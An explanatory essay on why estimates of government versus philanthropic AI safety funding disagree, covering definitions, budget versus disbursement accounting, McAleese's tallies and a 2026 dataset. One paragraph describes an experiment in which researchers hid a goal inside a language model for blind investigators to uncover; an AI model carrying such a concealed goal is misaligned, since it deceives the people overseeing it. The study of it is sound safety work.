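# Public and philanthropic shares of AI safety funding: how the estimates are made and why they disagree

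## What is being compared: funders, kinds of money and meanings of AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. For most of its short history, a handful of private donors paid for it. Governments started funding it mostly from 2023, when Britain and then other countries began to set up public bodies that test advanced AI models. The companies that build those models also employ their own safety researchers.

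Donors looking for neglected causes want to know how much AI safety work governments already fund, and researchers may worry about a field that depends on one wealthy family. Published estimates disagree about whether governments or philanthropists provide more of the money. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 dataset of 323 documented events in the field's history, dates the point when government funding overtook philanthropy to around 2023, while donors' own figures for the years since suggest that philanthropy is larger. Much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things, so a comparison needs to specify the year and the definition of AI safety.

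### The funders

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It grew out of a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who still supply most of its money. It began funding AI safety in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025) and also funds about a dozen other causes, including malaria vaccines and farm animal welfare.

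The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, has financed it since 2019. It gave about $35 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of grantmakers in the field. A number of smaller foundations, pooled funds and individual donors also give money.

Donors also fund each other, so adding their totals can count the same money twice. For example, Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants of its own. A tally could include both the original gift and the grants BlueDot makes from it. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns of such overlaps between its rows but treats them as too small to change the overall picture.

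Governments fund AI safety mainly through science agencies, which give research grants, mostly to universities, and through safety institutes, which spend money on their own staff and computing. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

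### Why company spending stays out

Comparisons of public and philanthropic funding usually leave out what AI companies spend on safety in-house, partly because companies rarely publish a safety budget that outsiders can check. Anyone who wants a figure has to guess how many employees work on safety, multiply that by a guessed cost per employee, and add a guess at computing costs.

Safety research and product development overlap, so better disclosure would not settle the matter. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer, began as a safety topic. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, it then became the standard way to tune commercial language models and part of ordinary machine learning. An engineer who works on it today may be making the model safer, more pleasant to use, or both,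 and there is no obvious rule for splitting her salary between safety and product development.

The kinds of money also differ in purpose. Coefficient Giving argues that competition pushes companies to underinvest in safety, because the firm at the frontier gets the rewards of advancing a technology while much of the risk falls on other people. If that is right, public and philanthropic money both serve to fill the gap that companies leave, so it makes sense to compare them. Coefficient Giving has an obvious interest in this argument, though economists say much the same about pollution. Investment differs from grants because investors expect a return. For that reason, the *Genealogy* records about $268.5 million of venture capital in safety startups but does not add it to its grant totals.

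A comparison that leaves out the companies can show only whether the public or the philanthropic sector spends more, and the companies may well outspend both.

Nor is the boundary clean. Three recent cases sit on it:

- The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It made no AI safety grants in 2025, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that it will give $250 million in 2026.
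- The seven co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, say they will give away 80% of their equity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts that at $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut. The pledge covers charity in general, and nobody knows what share will reach AI safety.
- OpenAI and Anthropic will offer up to £200 million of model credits, meaning free use of their systems, to a British government biosecurity initiative, as Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reported.

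The most workable rule is to classify funding by who gives it and what they give. A foundation or person who gives money to an outside recipient counts as a philanthropist, even if the money came from AI shares. Credits are a company contribution in kind, and counting them as public spending would be wrong because the British taxpayer did not buy them. Their cash value is also doubtful, since running a model for a partner probably costs its owner less than the list price. All three cases concern money promised or expected from 2026 on, so they barely affect the comparison for earlier years.

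### Two meanings of AI safety

In the narrow sense, AI safety means work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. The usual examples are loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system, and catastrophic misuse, where someone uses a model to cause harm on a very large scale. Most tallies of philanthropic grants use this meaning.

The broad sense, often called "trustworthy AI", covers research on the robustness, fairness, explainability, privacy and reliability of AI systems in general. Most public research programmes use this sense. Much work falls under both senses.

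In March 2025, for instance, Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers hid a goal inside a language model and investigators who did not know the goal had to uncover it. This work fits the narrow definition of AI safety because a capable system with a hidden goal is one of the standard routes to loss of control. It also fits the broad definition because it concerns how to explain what a model is doing and whether to rely on it. Anthropic paid for the experiment with its own money, so the funding was neither public nor philanthropic. But a university team could do the same work on a grant from either sector, and both definitions would count it.

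Suppose a team checks whether a bank's credit-scoring model turns down applicants from one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another. A public programme for trustworthy AI would readily fund this useful work, but only the broad definition of AI safety covers it, because the project doesn't address loss of control of an advanced system or mass harm.

Public and philanthropic funding are hard to compare because governments tend to define AI safety more broadly than donors do. Setting the whole of a government's trustworthy-AI programme against a donor's narrow-sense grants compares two different fields and tends to make the government look large. Counting only public money for projects whose descriptions mention catastrophic risk understates the government's contribution if part of the broad programme pays for relevant work under another label. Estimators therefore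 have to judge what fraction of a broad programme to count, and they can reach very different answers in good faith.

Official labels do not help much in deciding what counts as AI safety funding. The British package that includes the model credits came to around £600 million, and Reuters headlined it as AI security funding. Its biggest part goes to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. A laboratory that uses AI against disease is mostly a biosecurity project, though one can argue for counting this spending because such defences would also protect against a terrorist helped by an AI model. Coefficient Giving reports its biosecurity grants separately from its AI safety grants, so a fair comparison has to include both biosecurity budgets or neither.

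### Kinds of money

Estimates that cover the same sectors and use the same definition of AI safety can still give different totals, because "funding" can refer to money at several stages, from a politician's proposal to the payment a researcher receives.

The least firm government figure is a requested budget, which is the amount an agency or minister asks the legislature for. An appropriated budget is the amount the legislature provides for a given year. The United States has a step between the two, called authorisation, in which Congress permits a level of spending without providing the money.

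Figures for CAISI's annual funding differ by a factor of ten. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Only that amount counts in a comparison of what sectors pay. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Another bill, which would write CAISI into law and which the House science committee had advanced by July, provides $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would require.

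A programme envelope is the total that a government announces for a programme over its whole life, such as £100 million over four years. Governments favour this figure in press releases because it is the largest available. The programme may have no recipients when it is announced, and a later government can cut it.

A donor's commitment is money it has promised to a particular recipient, often payable over several years. Coefficient Giving's September 2026 account of its grantmaking, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, includes commitments of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Annualised, or spread evenly over those years, these grants come to about $35 million and $23 million a year. Coefficient Giving also states its yearly totals as commitments,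 so the total for a year in which it signs many long grants looks larger than the amount its recipients can spend that year.

A disbursement is money paid out in a given year, and it is the most reliable kind of figure. It can be much less than the amount pledged. The FTX Future Fund, a charity that drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began in 2022 with a pledge of about $160 million. The *Genealogy* puts its disbursements in named AI safety grants at $18.7 million before the exchange collapsed that November. The fund also supported other causes, so some of the gap probably reflects money meant for those causes rather than unpaid pledges. Still, a tally that counted the whole pledge as AI safety spending would have been too high by a factor of more than eight.

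One can count even money that has left the donor's account in two ways, either by adding up itemised grants, each a recorded award to a named recipient or programme, or by taking the donor's own total for each year. For Open Philanthropy, the *Genealogy* gets $176.77 million by the first method and about $304.5 million by the second. Adding these figures together would count many of the same dollars twice.

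### How bookkeeping alone can change the leader

An invented example shows how this affects a comparison. A government announces £100 million for AI safety over four years, and a donor pays out £40 million in each of those years. Everyone agrees on what AI safety means, and both funders pay in full. The table shows three ways to record the government's money, with the donor's payments below, all in millions of pounds.

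| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, all booked on announcement | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Government, annualised | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Government, as paid out after a slow start | 5 | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| Donor, as paid out | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Under the first method, the government leads by £60 million in year 1, and a headline could truthfully report that public money has overtaken philanthropy. If the same envelope is annualised, the donor leads by £15 million every year. If payments are recorded as they go out, the donor's lead falls from £35 million in year 1 to zero by year 4, so the government appears to be catching up. In every row, the donor pays £160 million over the four years and the government pays £100 million.

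A running total can also mislead. If the government's whole envelope is counted in the first year, the government leads by 100 to 40 after one year and by 100 to 80 after two, but the donor passes it in the third year with 120. A chart would show the donor overtaking the government even though neither had changed its plans.

The donor's accounting method can also change the result. If the donor had signed all four years of grants at the outset and reported them as commitments, its year 1 total would be £160 million against the government's £100 million, and the government would no longer lead when funding is counted at announcement. It is a mistake to compare one funder's promises with the other's payments.

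Funding totals are usually annualised to make them comparable, but this requires knowing how long the money has to last. If the invented envelope covered two and a half years, it would exactly match the donor's £40 million a year, and over any shorter period the government would be spending more. Real announcements sometimes leave the period out. In October 2026 the British government said that it would invest an additional £120 million in AISI, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave the sum without a number of years. That would be £60 million a year over two years, which is more than the invented donor gives, but only £30 million a year over four.

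## Tallies of philanthropic grants from 2014 to 2024

The belief that philanthropy paid for most AI safety work comes from a handful of estimates, nearly all by people in or close to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good, and Open Philanthropy supplied well over half of the movement's funding in 2019. Effective altruists took an early interest in AI risk and wanted to know how neglected the problem was. None of them were trying to compare philanthropic with government funding, so their estimates are of limited use for that comparison.

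### The early estimates

The $9 million figure for 2017 comes from Sebastian Farquhar, who published it in February of that year on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog. The same text appears in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that such a system kills everyone or does comparably permanent damage. In 2014, almost all of this work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which together spent $1.75 million. He put spending at $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

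The number for 2017 was a forecast, which he called a very loose guess. His table gives $9.09 million and his pie chart gives $10.5 million, partly because the chart includes an assumed $1 million for a rationality training centre for which the table has no figure. Later writers tend to quote $9 million as the field's actual spending.

Farquhar counted budgets rather than grants, so his figures may include government money. His table sorts technical work by where it took place (universities, companies or non-profits) and does not show who paid. Any public research grant held by a university centre on his list would be counted in the academic total. The public share was probably small, since he reports that most of the academic technical money came through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit to which Elon Musk had given $10 million in 2015. The $9.09 million includes $2.1 million for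 companies, based on a guess of $300,000 per researcher.

CEA's estimate excludes mainstream computer science research on verification and control because its relevance is hard to judge and its budgets are hard to find. The omission matters because there is a lot of this research, some of it might help with advanced AI, and public science agencies are its obvious funders. Excluding it is sensible, but we don't know how much funding was left out.

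The $40 million for 2019 comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within the effective altruism movement. The estimate covers only donors who explicitly give as part of effective altruism, so it excludes all government spending on AI safety. It also excludes the Gates Foundation, because a broader definition might have added billions of dollars of spending on health, pandemics and climate.

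To get the figure, 80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019, because the grants are uneven from year to year and often cover three years or more. It then guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to long-term future causes and to building the movement, and assigned part of that to AI based on its impression. It describes the results as extremely rough.

For 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million in *The Precipice* for what the world spent on making AI less risky. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), a guide for 80,000 Hours, put that year's spending on reducing the worst risks at around $50 million. The top of Ord's range is five times the bottom, which makes it too wide to help determine which sector paid.

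The 2019 figure is more than four times the 2017 figure. Some of that growth was surely real, but I would not calculate a growth rate from the two figures because they cover different things. Farquhar tried to count money when organisations spent it and included company researchers, while 80,000 Hours averaged the grants that donors had awarded and left companies out. Neither figure gives a government share.

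### McAleese's overview

The fullest tally is Stephen McAleese's overview of AI safety funding, published in July 2023 and updated in January 2025 with 2024 data. He wrote it mainly to help people find funding for their own work. That purpose favours funders who take applications over a government body that spends its budget on its own staff.

McAleese uses the narrow sense of AI safety, which he defines as research that aims to reduce risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks. He excludes fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. He gives this definition as his reason for focusing on effective-altruism funds and top AI labs, but the definition doesn't restrict who funds the work, so the focus follows only if hardly anyone else does.

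McAleese took the AI safety grants from the public databases of Open Philanthropy and other funds and added them up by year. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $3.1 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, often to individuals, with a median of $25,000 for AI safety. McAleese subtracted these transfers from Open Philanthropy's total to avoid double counting. He also counted Lightspeed Grants, a newer grantmaker funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, in the total for Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund.

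He did not spread multi-year grants over the years they covered, so his yearly figures for Open Philanthropy fluctuate. For example, he counted an $11 million, five-year grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, entirely in 2021.

The table gives his figures for 2023. Giving What We Can, in the fourth row, is a group whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity.

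| Source of money | 2023, $ million | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 46 | Grants database |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 30 | Published grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.3 | About two thirds of $6.67 million in grants |
| Individual donors and Giving What We Can | 2 | Rough guesses |
| AI companies' own safety teams | 32 | Guessed team sizes and salaries |
| Grant funds that AI companies announced | 20 | Two announcements of $10 million |
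| Academia | 1 | A model with a range of 0.22 to 64 |
| US National Science Foundation | 10 | Programme announcement |
| UK Foundation Model Taskforce | none given | Described as £100 million |

The three philanthropic funds total about $80 million. Academia and the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of university computer science, total $11 million, and Open Philanthropy funded a quarter of the foundation's programme. Philanthropic funding is about seven times as large by these figures.

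Some rows are less reliable than others. For the companies, McAleese guessed the size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Conjecture, and doubled a typical salary to cover overheads. The doubling is a compromise, since total expenses were 1.6 times wages at one safety non-profit and 3.3 times at another. His range for the four companies combined is $19 million to $54 million.

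The academic row is much less certain, and it matters more for the public share. The low end of $220,000 covers only academics connected to effective altruism, while the high end of $64 million includes everyone else whose work might count. McAleese chose $1 million because he thought funders like Open Philanthropy already paid for most academic safety groups. He mentions another writer's rough estimate that academia contributes about as much as effective altruism, but he preferred a conservative number. Using the high end instead would bring academia and the National Science Foundation to $74 million, close to the three funds' $80 million. Not all of that would be government money, since universities have other sources of income, but the seven-to-one lead depends on a judgement about which academics to count.

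### The missing taskforce

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI. McAleese describes this money in his list of other funding sources but leaves it out of both his chart of the major funds and his summary of the other sources. The summary does include about $1 million a year from Giving What We Can members.

Adding back the £100 million, about $125 million at the exchange rate of the time, would put government ahead of the three funds. Without it, government trails them by about $69 million, if all $11 million in the academic and National Science Foundation rows counts as public.

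- If the whole envelope goes into 2023, public money leads by about $136 million to $80 million.
- If the taskforce spends it evenly over a little under two years, the sectors tie.
- Over four years it adds about $31 million a year, and the public total is roughly half the philanthropic one.

The first of these is poor accounting, for the reasons that apply to any total programme budget. A government taskforce announced in April is also unlikely to be spending at its full rate by December. So philanthropy probably paid more in 2023 on this definition, but by a much smaller margin than seven to one.

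One reader of the overview included the taskforce in a forecast for 2024, entering $20 million for it and noting that the number of years was unclear. The forecast totaled $189 million for the field, with $134 million from philanthropic sources and $25 million from public ones, so including the taskforce does not automatically put governments ahead. Philanthropic figures can also be badly off. The forecast included $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, but when McAleese went through the 2024 grants, he put that institute at $5 million.

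McAleese's own total for 2024 is $111.2 million, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. The only government funding in it is again $10 million from the National Science Foundation. The total still excludes the British institute, which had by then been testing models for a year.

Readers easily lose sight of this scope when others cite the total. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a 2025 forum post (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or factor of ten), puts *global* AI safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million. The post argues that spending should be thousands of times higher. Leaving out a government budget hardly affects that argument, since doubling the total would still leave an enormous gap, but it could change the answer to the question of who pays for AI safety.

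The tally also leaves out philanthropic money, so its omissions do not all inflate donors' share of funding. McAleese excludes a cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. It was worth $665 million on paper, almost twice the $336 million he attributes to Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants over its whole history. Excluding it seems right, because the institute had not yet passed most of the money on to anyone doing safety work, and a volatile cryptocurrency holding may sell for far less than its nominal value.

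### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund is the hardest philanthropic entry to estimate. It pledged about $160 million, but the amount falls at each stage from pledge to payment.

In July 2022 the fund's leaders reported $132 million in grants and investments across all their causes and another $25 million in the pipeline, which together come close to the pledge. McAleese used the fund's grants database to estimate that only about $32 million went to AI safety between February and August. The largest example he lists is $5 million to the non-profit Ought to build Elicit, an AI research assistant. A stricter definition of safety work might exclude that grant, which would reduce the total by almost a sixth.

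He ended his count at the start of August because FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and recipients had to return many of the grants made after 11 August. He points out that even the $32 million may be too high, because the fund may not have paid every grant in its database.

McAleese's figure is an estimate of what the fund awarded, while the $18.7 million in *A genealogy of AI safety* is closer to a minimum for what recipients got, so the two don't really conflict. The true amount probably lies between them, and a tally of payments should start from the lower figure.

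Philanthropy led in 2022 whether the count uses the full $160 million or $18.7 million, since the tallies show almost no government money in the narrow sense that year. But a chart using $160 million would show philanthropic funding falling sharply in 2023, just as governments began to contribute, and a reader could easily mistake the effect of one fraudulent exchange's collapse for governments taking over from donors. Using $18.7 million removes most of that drop.

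### Did the tallies find that philanthropy led?

These tallies are weak evidence that governments weren't funding AI safety, because searches like these find mostly philanthropy whether or not governments are spending. If the American government had spent $200 million in 2019 on making AI systems verifiable and controllable, the 80,000 Hours figure for that year would still be $40 million, because it covers only one movement's donors. Farquhar's method would also have missed the money, unless it went to people who described their work as AI safety. McAleese did look at public funders, but the main chart in his overview comes from the databases of funds he had already picked.

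The best defence of searching among effective-altruism donors is that there was little other funding to find. Before 2023 few public programmes met the narrow definition, and those donors had more or less created the field, so the search covered most of it. Hilton makes this case in answer to a reader who asked why only about 300 people worked directly on the problem. He suggests that AI safety had been so neglected that anyone who started an organisation for it was likely to come from effective altruism, which made the field close to a subset of the movement. He adds that his focus on existential risk increases the overlap further.

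If people recognise AI safety work partly by its ties to effective altruism, the field will look like a subset of the movement whether or not it is one. Hilton based his headcount on a database of organisations and his own judgement of whether each research agenda was about AI safety. His 90% confidence interval ran from 100 to 1,500 people, and the upper end allows for many researchers whom the movement had not noticed.

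Still, the reply is mostly convincing for the years before 2023. McAleese covered government research funding in the United States and Britain, and the two public programmes he found that came closest to his definition both date from 2023. Farquhar asked people in the field which projects belonged on his list, and they probably would not all have missed a large public programme on superintelligence. Philanthropy very probably did pay more than governments for AI safety in the narrow sense through 2022, though the tallies were not designed to test this. The reply is no longer convincing from 2023, because McAleese found a £100 million public programme and left it out of the sum.

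## A 2026 dataset that puts governments ahead from 2023

The claim that governments now pay more than philanthropy comes from *A genealogy of AI safety*, posted in July 2026 on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts government programmes alongside donors' grants, which McAleese had not done. One of its main findings is that government money "quietly overtook philanthropy around 2023". The post also gives a total for every funder, so readers can check this claim. Whether it holds depends on which funders are compared and when a multi-year budget is counted.

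### How the author built it

Each row of the dataset records one event between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation, the publication of a paper or the award of a grant. The 323 rows cover 129 organisations and people and 18 research directions. Each row has a source and a note of the author's confidence in it. Most rows have nothing to do with money, and the funding comparison uses only 79 of them, which the author calls itemised grants. These total $763.6 million.

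That sum excludes venture capital and the annual totals the author gives for Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. The author plots pledges, organisations' yearly budgets and estimates of the whole field's spending as dots on a separate chart and does not add them up.

The dataset is only loosely itemised. Several of the largest rows are whole programmes, and the figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund are totals for entire grant rounds. One of those rounds, in early 2023, contained 30 grants.

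Two of the five caveats at the end of the post bear on who pays. The author warns that some of the money rows are announced programme budgets, not sums paid out, and that the number of events in a year partly reflects how hard the search was. The author therefore recommends money as a better guide to real activity, but the money rows depend on the search too. The Canadian, Australian, European Union and US military rows, which total $76 million, were all added in a late round of searching. That round also added Open Philanthropy grants for 2024, but only about $3.8 million.

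### The totals by funder

The amounts below are the author's, in millions of dollars. The subtotals are arithmetic.

| Funder | $ million | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and its forerunner taskforce | 159.0 | The £100 million taskforce budget, plus a research fund called the Alignment Project |
| ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research | 74.0 | The £59 million budget of its Safeguarded AI programme |
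| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 36.5 | C$50 million over five years |
| US National Science Foundation | 20.0 | A programme on safe learning systems |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | 19.7 | A$29.9 million over four years |
| US AI Safety Institute | 10.0 | An amount for 2024 |
| DARPA, the US military's research agency | 10.0 | One fiscal year of a programme called GARD |
| EU AI Office | 9.8 | €9.08 million |
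| All governments | 339.0 | |
| Open Philanthropy | 176.8 | Selected grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 144.0 | Round totals, 2020 to 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | 39.0 | Grants |
| FTX Future Fund | 18.7 | Grants paid to named recipients |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10.0 | Grants for the science of evaluations |
| Longview Philanthropy | 9.0 | Grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 6.4 | Grants |
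| Manifund | 5.4 | Grants |
| Jaan Tallinn, giving directly | 5.0 | Grants |
| Founders Pledge and Effektiv Spenden | 1.0 | Grants |
| All philanthropy | 415.4 | |
| AI Safety Fund | 9.2 | Two rounds of grants, 2024 and 2025 |

The three groups add up to the published $763.6 million. Governments provide 44.4% of it, philanthropy 54.4% and companies 1.2%.

The government rows cover different lengths of time, such as five years for Canada and one for DARPA. The American institute has received $10 million in each of three fiscal years, so its single $10 million row leaves out $20 million. The author notes a yearly budget of about £50 million for AISI but does not add it to the total, and the German, Indian and Singaporean institutes have no amount listed. These gaps make government funding look smaller than it is.

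The dataset also counts some money in the wrong group. The author notes that the National Science Foundation's $20 million overlaps with $5 million from Open Philanthropy, and that the Alignment Project overlaps with money from OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences. The author classes the AI Safety Fund as corporate, but it had philanthropic backers as well as AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names four of the philanthropic backers, including Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. At $9.2 million, the fund is too small to affect the comparison, however it is classified.

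The Long-Term Future Fund's annual totals in the dataset add up to $3.64 million, less than its $6.41 million of itemised grants, although a donor's total should include everything it gave. Both figures look too low. In the fund's payout report, *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put payments at $12.16 million for the sixteen months from January 2022. Not all of that went to AI, but if two thirds did, which is McAleese's share for 2023, the fund paid out about $8 million for AI safety, more than the dataset records for the fund's whole history. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, so adding the difference to the dataset would count some of it twice.

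### Ahead of Open Philanthropy, behind donors as a group

The body of the post makes a narrower claim, that governments caught up with and passed Open Philanthropy. This is true of the totals to June 2026. The governments' $339 million is almost twice Open Philanthropy's itemised $176.8 million, and 11% more than the $304.5 million in its annual totals.

Even so, the 2023 date is doubtful. By the end of that year the government rows came to about $145 million, from the £100 million taskforce and at most $20 million from the National Science Foundation. Open Philanthropy's annual totals had reached about $276 million by then. On that series, government funding was roughly half of Open Philanthropy's in 2023 and passed it later.

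Government funding can exceed Open Philanthropy's without exceeding all philanthropic funding. The comparison shows that the field no longer has one dominant funder, but it sets public bodies in several countries against one foundation and leaves out $239 million from other donors.

Once those donors are included, governments still trail philanthropy by $76 million in the running total of itemised rows. The dataset's cumulative chart instead uses annual totals for Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, which raises philanthropy to about $540 million and lowers the government share to 38%.

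Adding two missing years of the American institute's funding and one more year of AISI's budget would raise the government total by about $82 million, enough to reverse philanthropy's lead in the itemised rows. Closing philanthropy's $201 million lead in the annual totals would take much more. The annual totals are the better basis for comparison because the itemised rows include only some of Open Philanthropy's grants, so philanthropy's cumulative lead looks fairly secure up to 2024, when the annual totals end.

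### New money from 2023

The author's claim is best supported if it refers to new money. The post lists $242 million of itemised grants for 2022 and 2023 together, and $335 million from 2024 to June 2026. FTX and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $36.8 million of that total in 2022, which leaves at most $540 million from 2023 onwards. All $339 million of government money dates from that later period. Donors and companies therefore gave no more than about $201 million in the same period, and governments lead by at least five to three.

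By the same subtraction, at most $205 million of the two-year total belongs to 2023. The British taskforce accounts for $125 million of that, so its row alone puts governments ahead of all other funders combined. Without it, governments would have at most the National Science Foundation's $20 million, less than half of what the dataset records for the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year.

That row records the full announced budget in the year of the announcement. The ARIA, Canadian and Australian rows are also stated programme budgets. These four rows total $255 million, three quarters of the government money in the dataset. Canada's C$50 million ($36.5 million) is spread over five years, about $7.3 million a year, but the total includes all of it, even though at least half of that period remained when the data ended.

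Donors' multi-year grants get the same treatment, but here the shared rule makes governments' share look larger after 2023. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Booking that grant in 2019 moves several years of later support out of the period when governments supposedly took over, while booking Canada's budget at its announcement pulls future spending into that period.

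The thin coverage of Open Philanthropy pushes the same way. After subtracting the British taskforce, FTX and the Survival and Flourishing Fund from the $242 million for 2022 and 2023, only $38 million remains for every other funder in both years. Open Philanthropy alone gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023, by the author's own account. For 2024, the $3.8 million of itemised grants compares with three larger figures:

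- about $28 million for technical safety, from the grants database, which the author uses as the annual total;
- "about $50 million", which the author quotes from Open Philanthropy itself;
- $63.6 million in McAleese's tally.

Replacing the $3.8 million with the highest of these would raise the ceiling for donors and companies from $201 million to about $261 million. That is still below $339 million, so the missing 2024 grants alone cannot reverse the result. Recording whole budgets at announcement matters more, because it affects $255 million. Open Philanthropy's giving in 2025 could also matter, because the author had no AI total for that year and the donor's later figures are much larger.

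The author also treats pledged and announced money inconsistently. For the FTX Future Fund, the grant total includes only the $18.7 million paid out, not the much larger pledge, and the post presents the gap as a warning about announcements. But the total includes the full announced budgets of four government programmes. If the author moved those budgets to the chart of pledges, alongside FTX's pledge, the government total would fall to $84 million, compared with $415 million for philanthropy.

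Leaving government budgets out altogether would go too far, because it would hide real spending by AISI and ARIA. FTX collapsed in a fraud, while a British or Canadian budget is likely to be spent more or less as planned, even if slowly. Counting the part of each budget that falls within the period is more sensible, and the rows for Canada and Australia give enough information to do this. The £100 million row does not give a duration, which is a problem because that row determines whether governments lead in 2023.

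So the claim about new money is correct for announced funding, but the dataset does not show that governments paid out more than donors in 2023 or any year since.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's yearly figures

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the second-largest donor in the table and publishes enough detail for outsiders to check the yearly amounts. It collects applications and organises their assessment, then donors, mainly Tallinn, pay the grants. The right-hand column shows the fund's own figures, from a copy of its home page that Longterm Wiki, a reference site, saved in February 2026.

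| Year | Dataset, $ million | Fund's own figure, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | not included | 2 |
| 2020 | 5.45 | 5 |
| 2021 | 19.4 | 20 |
| 2022 | 18.1 | 16 |
| 2023 | 42.3 | 33 |
| 2024 | 24.0 | 41 |
| 2025 | 34.9 | 35 |
| Total | 144.0 | 152 |

The totals are close, but the two columns differ widely for 2023 and 2024. In the dataset, the fund's giving falls by 43% between those years, just as government funding appears, while in the fund's own figures it rises by 24%.

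The $42.3 million for 2023 comes from two rounds. The grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) total about $20.5 million. For the second half of the year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) expected to distribute $21.29 million. The sum, about $41.8 million, is close to the dataset's figure, given that the fund sometimes adds grants to its lists later.

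The second round includes $9.62 million that Lightspeed Grants recommended. Lightspeed ran its own assessment with different people, and Tallinn asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund to include the results in its announcement. Subtracting the $9.62 million from $42.3 million leaves $32.7 million, which rounds to the fund's own figure of $33 million.

Lightspeed probably also explains most of the gap between $42.3 million and McAleese's $30 million for the same year. McAleese wrote that he had counted Lightspeed's grants under the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but he may have missed most of them. The fund describes its public grant list as covering grants from its own two processes, so a tally based on that list could easily leave out Lightspeed's.

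The other possible explanation is money for causes besides AI, which McAleese would have excluded. At least $4 million of the first 2023 round went to such causes, including $1.16 million for a group that plans how to feed people after a global disaster and $1.24 million for a prediction market. But if his $30 million included Lightspeed's grants, he must have excluded more than $12 million for other causes, or 29% of the year's total. That seems high, because *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a review of the 89 organisations the fund recommended in 2025, puts the AI share of that year's money at about 86%, leaving 14% for everything else. The $30 million is easier to explain if it leaves out both Lightspeed grants and some money for other causes.

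If 86% held for every year, the fund's AI money would come to about $124 million instead of $144 million, and the government share of the whole dataset would rise from 44% to 46%, still below philanthropy's share.

The figures for 2024 are harder to reconcile. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives $19.86 million for that year's round, which is below the dataset's $24.0 million and less than half of the fund's own $41 million. In 2024 the fund also began making grants through a committee that chooses recipients without waiting for applications, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Those grants could account for much of the difference. The fund's figures for 2023 and 2024 together still exceed the dataset's by almost $8 million, so counting grants in different calendar years cannot fully explain the disagreement.

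For 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives $34.92 million, which matches the dataset's figure after rounding.

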